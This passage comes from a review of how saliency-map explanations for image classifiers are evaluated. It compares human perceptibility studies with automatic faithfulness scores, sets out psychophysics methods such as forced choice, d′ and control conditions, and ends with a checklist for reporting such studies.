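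| Random ranking | 0.334 | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.354 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The order of the five rows for people has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the keep test on both sets of photographs. With the remove test, the correlation is 0 for food and 0.3 for animals. With the two tests that use retraining, it is between 0.7 and 0.9. These correlations are rough because there are only five rows, and most are higher because the random ranking comes last almost everywhere. Even so, the results for the keep and remove tests differ sharply. Grad-CAM was best for people and in the keep test, but it did worse than a random ranking in the remove test on food.

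The keep test probably agrees with people because it shows the classifier the same pictures that people see, and connected patches like Grad-CAM's help both recognize the object. In the remove test, taking out one patch can leave much of the object intact, whereas taking out pixels along every edge damages the whole image. Lu and colleagues remark that removing many pixels amounts to adding noise, which can mislead a classifier. Guided backpropagation's good scores in the remove test may therefore be due more to this damage than to the loss of pixels the classifier relied on.

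Lu and colleagues treat the workers' results as the truth and rate the keep test highest because its results are closest to the workers'. The keep test is therefore a good substitute for a reveal test, but not necessarily a good test of faithfulness, since Müller and colleagues' viewers did best with cut-outs that contained no information about the network.

### Does a better score mean a more useful map?

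*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) compared a faithfulness score with how well people learned to predict a classifier. In each of three rounds, the 1,150 participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. Each group's usefulness score is its accuracy divided by that of a group that never saw maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped.

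The study had three tasks. In one, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, half of which the classifier got wrong. The study covered six saliency methods and a control map, which marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier.

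| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves, and no method helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues plotted these scores against faithfulness, measured by the deletion test, and found a weak, possibly negative relation. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful. But each task has only six points, too few to rule out a moderate positive relation.

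They also tried two other predictors of usefulness. One was the complexity of a map, measured by its compressed file size. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but leaves showed no clear pattern. The other was how similar the two classes' highlighted regions looked, according to a formula that approximates human judgements. Maps were much less useful when the regions looked alike. As with the blood vessels in retinal photographs, a map can mark a fox's ears without showing which feature of them matters. The correlation with similarity was strong, but the three tasks differ in many ways, so something else may have made the foxes hard.

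Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, used localisation scores instead. They showed 320 lay people a photograph with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a map made by Grad-CAM or by extremal perturbation, which searches for the region of a given size that most raises the label's score. Another group saw a heatmap from software that marks the main object in a photograph without using the classifier.

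On ImageNet photographs, including some altered to mislead the classifier, participants were right 72.4 per cent of the time with no map, 72.6 with Grad-CAM, 73.9 with extremal perturbation and 72.1 with the main-object heatmap. Three similar photographs from the training set raised accuracy more, to 76.1 per cent. On photographs of dog breeds, extremal perturbation lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 56.7 per cent.

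For each photograph, Nguyen and colleagues compared participants' accuracy with the map's scores on the pointing game and two measures of overlap. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for overlap and 0.15 for a yes-or-no version of overlap. All the other correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between photographs. The comparison used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, because the marked boxes belong to the true label. The right answer was always "yes", so the correlations can't show whether well-placed maps help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

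Ratings agree better with localisation, as one would expect if people judge a map by whether it covers the object. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021), 200 online workers rated from 1 to 10 how well Grad-CAM maps explained a classifier's labels for cats and dogs. The ratings correlated at 0.27 with how closely the map matched the animal's outline, and at 0.43 with how closely it matched a graded mask built from the areas that ten other people had marked as most relevant. This mask often gave more weight to faces.

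Mohseni and colleagues say that their mask doesn't measure fidelity to the model. It can't, because they removed any background that annotators had marked. Raters also judged maps that missed part of the animal more harshly than maps that extended beyond it, much like the participants in Zhao and colleagues' study.

### Seven scores and three methods

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of measure in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. They analysed data from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps and estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet50 would label correctly. They also predicted whether it would be right on six more photographs.

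| Measure | What it measures | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy, in points | Understanding | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | Understanding | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Faithfulness | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | Faithfulness | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
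| Energy-based pointing game (higher is better) | Localisation | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Entropy (lower is more concentrated) | Conciseness | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sparseness | Conciseness | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability under small changes to the image | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |

Monotonicity, one of the automatic measures, is the correlation between the saliency scores and the model's score as pixels return to the image. Guided backpropagation did best on most of the automatic measures, but Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy best. Grad-CAM users also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users, but not significantly fewer than guided backpropagation users. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups.

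The way the maps were displayed may account for some of Grad-CAM's advantage. The study showed Grad-CAM maps on top of the photograph, LIME maps over a faint copy of it, and guided backpropagation maps with no photograph behind them. The original photograph appeared above each map, but participants given guided backpropagation maps had to match the map to the photograph by eye.

Kares and colleagues checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. Better deletion scores went with smaller errors for guided backpropagation and LIME, and better localisation scores did so for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. But better insertion scores went with larger errors for LIME, as did better monotonicity scores for guided backpropagation. Scores that are all supposed to measure faithfulness were therefore related to people's errors in opposite directions.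 Each result rests on only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. For example, the accuracy for some classes may have been easier to guess.

Kares and colleagues probably misinterpret their sparseness scores. They treat low sparseness as concise, and so report the surprising result that more concise maps went with larger errors for guided backpropagation and LIME. On that reading, sparseness and entropy rank the three methods in opposite orders, and the thin lines of guided backpropagation count as the least concise. The values look like a Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps. If so, sparser maps went with smaller errors in those two groups.

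### Perceptible or faithful, both or neither

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that perceptibility tests and faithfulness tests measure different properties. A saliency map can have either property without the other, and the studies include an example of each case.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceptible** | Grad-CAM maps of the husky-and-wolf classifier, which apparently led viewers to the background it relied on | Heatmaps that clearly mark the main object in a photograph but don't use the classifier |
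| **Not perceptible** | The scattered 5 per cent of pixels that kept CIFAR-10 networks accurate but left volunteers right only 19 per cent of the time | A random ranking of pixels, which did worst with people and in the keep test |

The main-object heatmaps are a clearer example of a perceptible but unfaithful map than guided backpropagation, because nobody disputes that they ignore the classifier. Even so, participants judged ImageNet labels about as accurately with them as with Grad-CAM. These heatmaps might also do well on a deletion test when the classifier happens to rely on the main object. The high score would be correct for that classifier, but only by coincidence, and it would drop sharply for a classifier that relied on grass.

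A viewer may also want a saliency map to answer a different question from the one an automatic test evaluates. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that deletion and insertion concern a single label, such as "husky". A viewer may instead want to know why the model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". Fur texture might separate these two breeds but be irrelevant to why the model classified the image as a dog rather than a cat. A map that is faithful for one question can therefore mislead a viewer who is asking another.

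### How far can the faithfulness tests be trusted?

Faithfulness tests disagree with each other even though they are meant to measure the same property. Guided backpropagation had the best deletion-type scores in the studies by Lu and colleagues and by Kares and colleagues, although it had failed the randomisation check. One possible reason is that most image classifiers rely on edges. Removing edges from an image would then worsen the performance of almost any trained network, so a map of edges would score well on deletion whether or not it depended on the network being explained.

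Faithfulness scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. In September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and without lesion. They ran the deletion test with the removed patches filled with black, white or the scan's own darkest value. They also used attention masking, which leaves the chosen patches out of the transformer's calculations, so it needs no filling. The table gives the deletion scores of a random ranking and four of the methods. Lower scores are better.

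| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All four methods are clearly better than a random ranking with attention masking, but with black patches HiResCAM is slightly worse than random and the other three are hardly better. The scores average over three classes, so a classifier that assigned every scan to the same class would score about 0.33. The random ranking comes close to this with black patches, probably because a few black patches anywhere in the scan are enough to stop the classifier from distinguishing scans. The black value was far outside the range of real scans.

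Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the filling, but the ranking of the methods in the table changes less than this suggests. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are always the best two, with overlapping margins of error, and Grad-SAM is always ahead of HiResCAM. The test's ability to separate any method from chance changes most. The classifier was also right on only 57 per cent of the test scans, so a more accurate one might react differently.

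Elisha and colleagues report more stable results on ordinary photographs. They used black pixels in their main tests of ten saliency methods, and the trends stayed the same with blur, noise and other fillings. The two studies used different models, images and versions of the test, so a filling that works in one setting may not work in another. A low correlation between people's results and a deletion score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers have first shown that the deletion test separates good maps from random ones on that model.

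Even a working test can miss differences that viewers notice at once. On a scan without a lesion, the maps from Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout looked noticeably different, although the two methods had almost the same scores. On a malignant scan, the methods that explain a particular class had widely different scores, but they all highlighted the lesion, so a clinician choosing by how well a method found it would have had little reason to prefer one.

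### Are the human tests too easy or too noisy?

Noise probably doesn't explain the results of the large reveal tests. Lu and colleagues recalculated their scores with fewer answers, averaging only 0.3 workers for each combination of photograph and method. Grad-CAM still came first, guided backpropagation second and the random ranking last on both sets of photographs. Only SmoothGrad and plain gradients changed places, on the animal photographs, and their scores were already close. Individual workers varied a great deal, but this averaged out over hundreds of photographs.

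Noise is a bigger problem when researchers correlate scores for single photographs. Nguyen and colleagues guaranteed only two viewers for each photograph and map. With two viewers, accuracy on a photograph can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and scores that coarse would hide much of any real relation between perceptibility and faithfulness.

A task can also be too easy or too hard for a map to make much difference. Participants in that study judged ImageNet labels about equally well with and without a map, because they could judge from the photograph itself. No score of a map's quality can predict answers that hardly depend on the map. The fox task was so hard that no map helped. In Biessmann and Refiano's study, only the middle steps distinguished the methods, because people recognised the expressions reliably with any method once more than 45 per cent of the pixels were visible.

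Better human tests would remove some of this noise, but they wouldn't necessarily make perceptibility and faithfulness scores agree. The reveal tests gave the most consistent results with people, but viewers can succeed in them by recognising the photograph, regardless of what the model did with it.

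## How can a test be made to measure perception rather than guessing?

A viewer who correctly names the object in a cut-out may have recognised the highlighted part, but may also have guessed, ruled out the other options, recognised the shape of the mask or remembered the photograph from an earlier trial. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because cautious viewers say "no" or "I don't know" to pictures they partly recognise. Vision scientists have dealt with these problems for decades, and most of their solutions also work for saliency maps.

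### Forced choice and the guessing rate

Asking people whether they saw something measures their caution as well as their perception. In an experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), participants judged which arm of a cross was longer while an unexpected red line appeared nearby. Afterwards, 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people had to say whether the line had been on the left or the right, 63.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

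A forced-choice test avoids this problem by making every viewer pick an answer, even if it is a guess. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had them choose one of 16 categories. The guessing rate was therefore one in 16. If viewers who don't recognise a picture choose evenly among the options, the share who did recognise it is

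recognised = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate).

The same accuracy can therefore mean different things in different tests:

| Options | Guessing rate | Share who recognised the picture if accuracy is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 67% |
| 16 | 6% | 73% |

Viewers often do better than the guessing rate without recognising anything, because they can rule out some of the options. In the first experiment by Müller and colleagues, people did very well on trials where the word didn't match the cut-out, whichever method had produced the cut-out, so those trials, half of the total, revealed almost nothing about the maps. Wrong options should be similar to the right one, as they were in the second experiment. Müller and colleagues also suggest showing the options only after the picture, so that viewers don't look for a particular object.

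An "I don't know" button makes the score depend again on how cautious people are. When Biessmann and Refiano showed 6 per cent of a face, workers chose an emotion 663 times and "I don't know" 1,197 times. With little of the face visible, accuracy fell to as low as 20 per cent, below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. If the workers had guessed instead of pressing the button, accuracy at the 6 per cent step would have been about 32 points higher. Part of guided backpropagation's lead in that test may reflect workers' greater willingness to answer.

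Researchers can correct for such a button. *The neural basis of spatial vision losses in the dysfunctional visual system* assumes a guessing rate of 50 per cent when nobody uses the button and lowers it as use rises, reaching zero when people use it on at least 70 per cent of trials. But the researchers derived this rule from simulations of their own task, so it may not suit other tasks. It is simpler to leave the button out and, after viewers have chosen, ask how confident they are.

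### The accuracy curve and its threshold

A test with a single visible area can easily be too hard or too easy to distinguish between maps. Showing several areas gives a curve of accuracy against visible area, which vision scientists call a psychometric function. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual form:

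accuracy at area x = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x).

Here γ is the guessing rate and λ is the lapse rate, the rate of mistakes unrelated to the picture, such as pressing the wrong key. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as more of the image becomes visible. The threshold is the visible area at which accuracy reaches a chosen level, often where F is one half.

If, for example, viewers choose among four labels and lapse on 2 per cent of trials, the halfway level is 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 62 per cent correct. If viewers reach it with 6 per cent of the image visible for one map and 12 per cent for another, the second map has to reveal twice as much of the image for the same recognition. Thresholds from tests with different numbers of options are comparable only if they correspond to the same value of F, because a fixed target of 75 per cent correct is harder to reach with 16 options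 than with two.

The steps should be closer together at small areas, where a little more of the image makes the most difference. Biessmann and Refiano spaced theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Researchers should also publish the whole curve, because a single threshold would not show if two curves cross, with one map better when little of the image is visible and the other better when more of it is.

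Response times are harder to interpret than accuracy, because a fast answer is evidence of an easy picture only if it is also correct. In Biessmann and Refiano's study, workers answered quickly when most of the face was hidden, apparently because they gave up, and took longest when around 15 per cent of it was visible.

### Separating sensitivity from willingness to say "match"

Tests that ask whether a label fits a cut-out need a further step, because some viewers say "match" more readily than others. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell matches from mismatches. In its terms, which *Beyond detection rate* introduces, saying "match" is a hit on a matching trial and a false alarm on a non-matching one. Nartker and colleagues give the two formulas:

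d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 when viewers can't tell matches from mismatches. The criterion, c, is positive when viewers are reluctant to say "match" and negative when they say it readily.

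The figures below are invented.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" on matching trials (hits) | 90% | 70% |
| "Match" on non-matching trials (false alarms) | 30% | 10% |
| z(hit rate) | 1.282 | 0.524 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.524 | −1.282 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, c | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy if half the trials match | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy if 80% of the trials match | 86% | 74% |

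Viewers tell matches from mismatches equally well with both maps, but they are more willing to say "match" with map A. A researcher who counted only hits would therefore conclude that map A is much easier to recognise. Overall accuracy shows that viewers do equally well with both maps only if half the trials are matches. If matches are more common, map A gets a higher accuracy just because viewers say "match" more often.

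The calculation assumes that viewers' evidence varies equally on both types of trial, and confidence ratings can help to check this. The calculation fails when viewers get every matching trial right, because z(100%) is infinite. Nartker and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). For example, 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 per cent.

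### Control conditions

Even a high d′ doesn't show that the saliency map deserves the credit. Viewers may recognise the object from almost any part of the image, or from a picture that owes nothing to the model. Each of these controls tests one such explanation:

| Control | What it rules out if the map does clearly better |
|---|---|
| A random mask of equal area | That any part of the image would do |
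| The mask's outline without its content | That the shape of the mask reveals the answer |
| An edge-detector map | That drawing the image's edges is enough |
| A map from a randomised model | That the method produces equally readable pictures without anything the model has learned |

Two more conditions serve as reference points and are not meant to be beaten. A human-drawn region shows how well people can do with the same visible area. The full image shows whether viewers know the object and its name, and their mistakes on it give an estimate of the lapse rate.

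A random mask should match the real one in shape as well as area. People recognise connected patches more easily than scattered pixels, so comparing a compact map with random pixels would mostly measure the effect of scattering. Moving the map's own mask to a random place in the image solves this.

The outline control is needed because a mask alone can reveal what an image shows. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* reports that a network trained on masks alone, without any of the image's pixels, identified the class of CIFAR-10 images with almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar effect from blacking out the object itself. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, this reduced the networks' accuracy much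 less than a masking method that conceals the shape better.

People are also good at recognising objects from their outlines. *Evaluating the contribution of shape attributes to recognition* notes that people can often identify an object from its silhouette, and shows a monkey that remains recognisable when only a string of dots marks its boundary. *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* found 100 objects that at least 70 per cent of healthy volunteers had identified from the contour and at least 70 per cent from the silhouette. A saliency map that traces a lighthouse could therefore pass a reveal test even if the visible area were filled with plain grey, so the control is to show viewers that grey shape.

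Changing the mask is less reliable. A rectangular mask hides the object's outline, but *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* warns that it may also cover parts that should stay visible, and may suggest a class such as "box" or "crate". *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder for a network to detect. In a reveal test with 95 per cent of the image hidden, this method would probably smear the visible colours across most of the picture.

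An edge-detector map is a demanding control because people need little more than edges to recognise an object. Participants in Geirhos and colleagues' study recognised objects from silhouettes and from edges alone far better than networks did. If viewers do as well with an edge map or a map from a randomised model as with the saliency map, the saliency map's readability is not evidence that it reflects the model.

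Geirhos and colleagues also showed pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that such networks are inherently biased towards texture. They systematically suppressed shape, texture and colour cues instead of setting them against each other, and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape. A conflict test shows which cue the viewer favours, but not whether the viewer could have used the other one. To find out which cues in a saliency map people can use, researchers should therefore remove them one at a time.

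### Order effects and repeated images

Revealing one image in steps saves viewers' time but makes each viewer's answers depend on their earlier ones. Someone who decides early that a shape is a windmill may keep that answer after the picture becomes clear. In the crowdsourced test by Lu and colleagues, workers also learned at each new step that their last guess had been wrong, so they could work through the list by elimination.

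Showing the same image with several methods causes a similar problem. Biessmann and Refiano's workers had recognised the expression by the end of one series, so those who remembered the face could answer correctly at the first step of its next series, which used another method. Because the order was random, this doesn't favour one method on average, but remembered faces probably make the methods look more alike than they are.

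Müller and colleagues recruited 24 people for each of their first two experiments, one for each possible order of the four types of cut-out. This balances the effects of practice across methods, but practice may still help more with some images than with others. The researchers point out that four cut-outs of one lighthouse can look almost identical, while four cut-outs of one office may show different furniture.

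The safest design shows each viewer each image only once, with one method and one visible area, and rotates the combinations among viewers. This takes more people, and the results describe the group instead of any one viewer. Nartker and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because a stimulus can be unexpected only once. They gave 25,000 people one critical trial each and analysed the pooled answers as if they came from one "super subject".

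### Choosing viewers, measures and display settings

The viewers in a test should be the people who will use the maps. Lay viewers are suitable for photographs of everyday objects, but usually not for medical images. Experts bring habits from their work, including expectations about how common a disease is. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on identifying immature blood cells. The researchers varied how common these cells were and whether observers received feedback, and measured sensitivity and criterion separately. A perceptibility test with clinicians should also measure these separately, since a map might change how readily clinicians report a disease without helping them recognise it.

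Ratings show what viewers like, but they are a poor substitute for measuring performance. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people chess tactics using a computer that recommended moves. One group received no explanations, another received empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They were then tested and scored in a way that rewarded speed and few mistakes. The average scores were 0.110 with no explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.129 with useful ones. The group given useful explanations scored significantly higher than the group given empty ones, but not significantly higher than the group given none.

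Neither satisfaction nor ratings of how much the explanations explained differed significantly between the groups. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people are equally satisfied with empty and useful explanations. With about 30 raters per group, the study could have missed a real difference, but it shows that ratings can fail to detect a difference that appears in performance. A study that relies on ratings should include a placebo, such as a heatmap computed for a different image, as well as a group with no map.

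Ratings can also look more trustworthy than they are because they tend to be consistent. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, ratings varied less from image to image than error rates did, but the ratings measured how typical a cut-out looked, not whether people could recognise it.

Researchers should fix the display settings before collecting answers, because the settings can favour one map over another. Zhao and colleagues found that people were most likely to accept masks and contours at a low cut-off when the map did not cover the whole object, and at a higher cut-off when it extended beyond it. A researcher who picked the cut-off after seeing the results could make either type of map look better. In early trials where participants saw one display at a time, answers varied greatly and depended on the order of the maps. Zhao and colleagues therefore showed nine displays together, which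 gives viewers a basis for comparison but makes each judgement depend on the other eight.

### How many viewers and how many images?

A study needs enough images as well as enough viewers. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about people and photographs in general, so they should treat both as random samples. In the simplest design, every viewer judges every image with both maps. The uncertainty in the difference between the maps is then

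standard error = √(a²/V + b²/I + e²/(V × I)),

where V is the number of viewers and I the number of images. The difference between the maps varies from viewer to viewer with a standard deviation of a and from image to image with a standard deviation of b, while e is the remaining noise in single answers. More viewers reduce the first and last terms but leave the middle one unchanged.

For an invented example, let a be 10 percentage points, b 20 and e 40:

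| Viewers | Images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 5.2 points |
| 240 | 20 | 4.6 points |
| 24 | 200 | 2.5 points |

Using ten times as many images halves the uncertainty, whereas getting the same total number of answers from ten times as many viewers barely reduces it. With only 20 photographs of each type, as in Müller and colleagues' experiments, one or two unusual images can determine a result. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between individual images, so their results are more certain to hold for new participants than for new photographs. A mixed-effects model can account for both kinds of difference.

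Researchers also need to set their rules for excluding data in advance. Shymanski and colleagues dropped test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 163 of 371 attempts, perhaps including many by people whom the explanations had not helped. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, one participant had error rates of 40 to 45 per cent on indoor scenes for three of the four types of cut-out. Excluding this person would have made two more comparisons significant, but the researchers saw no theoretical reason to do so and repeated the experiment with new people.

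### A reporting checklist

Few researchers who publish explanation methods test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 papers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, reports that studies often omit information about participants, describe procedures unclearly or leave measures unspecified, and calls for standard reporting guidelines. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) adds that what a study should measure depends on the system and its users. *WebXAII* (2025), which presents software for running user studies, cites a taxonomy that describes them by task, participants and design.

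For a perceptibility test, a report should cover at least the following:

- **Claim:** whether the test concerns reading the display, recognising the highlighted part or understanding the model.
- **Task:** the exact question, the answer options, the guessing rate and whether viewers could decline to answer.
- **Images:** how many there were, how the researchers chose them and what share of trials matched.
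- **Display:** the visible area, the filling, the colour scale or cut-off, the size on screen and the viewing time.
- **Viewers:** how many took part, their expertise and familiarity with AI, and any training or qualification test.
- **Order:** how often each viewer saw each image, and how the researchers arranged the trials.
- **Controls:** the results for each control, alongside those for the saliency maps.
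- **Results:** hits and false alarms separately, the full accuracy curve if there were several areas, and the uncertainty across both viewers and images.
- **Exclusions:** the rules, when the researchers set them and what the results look like without them.
- **Materials:** the pictures, the individual answers and the code.
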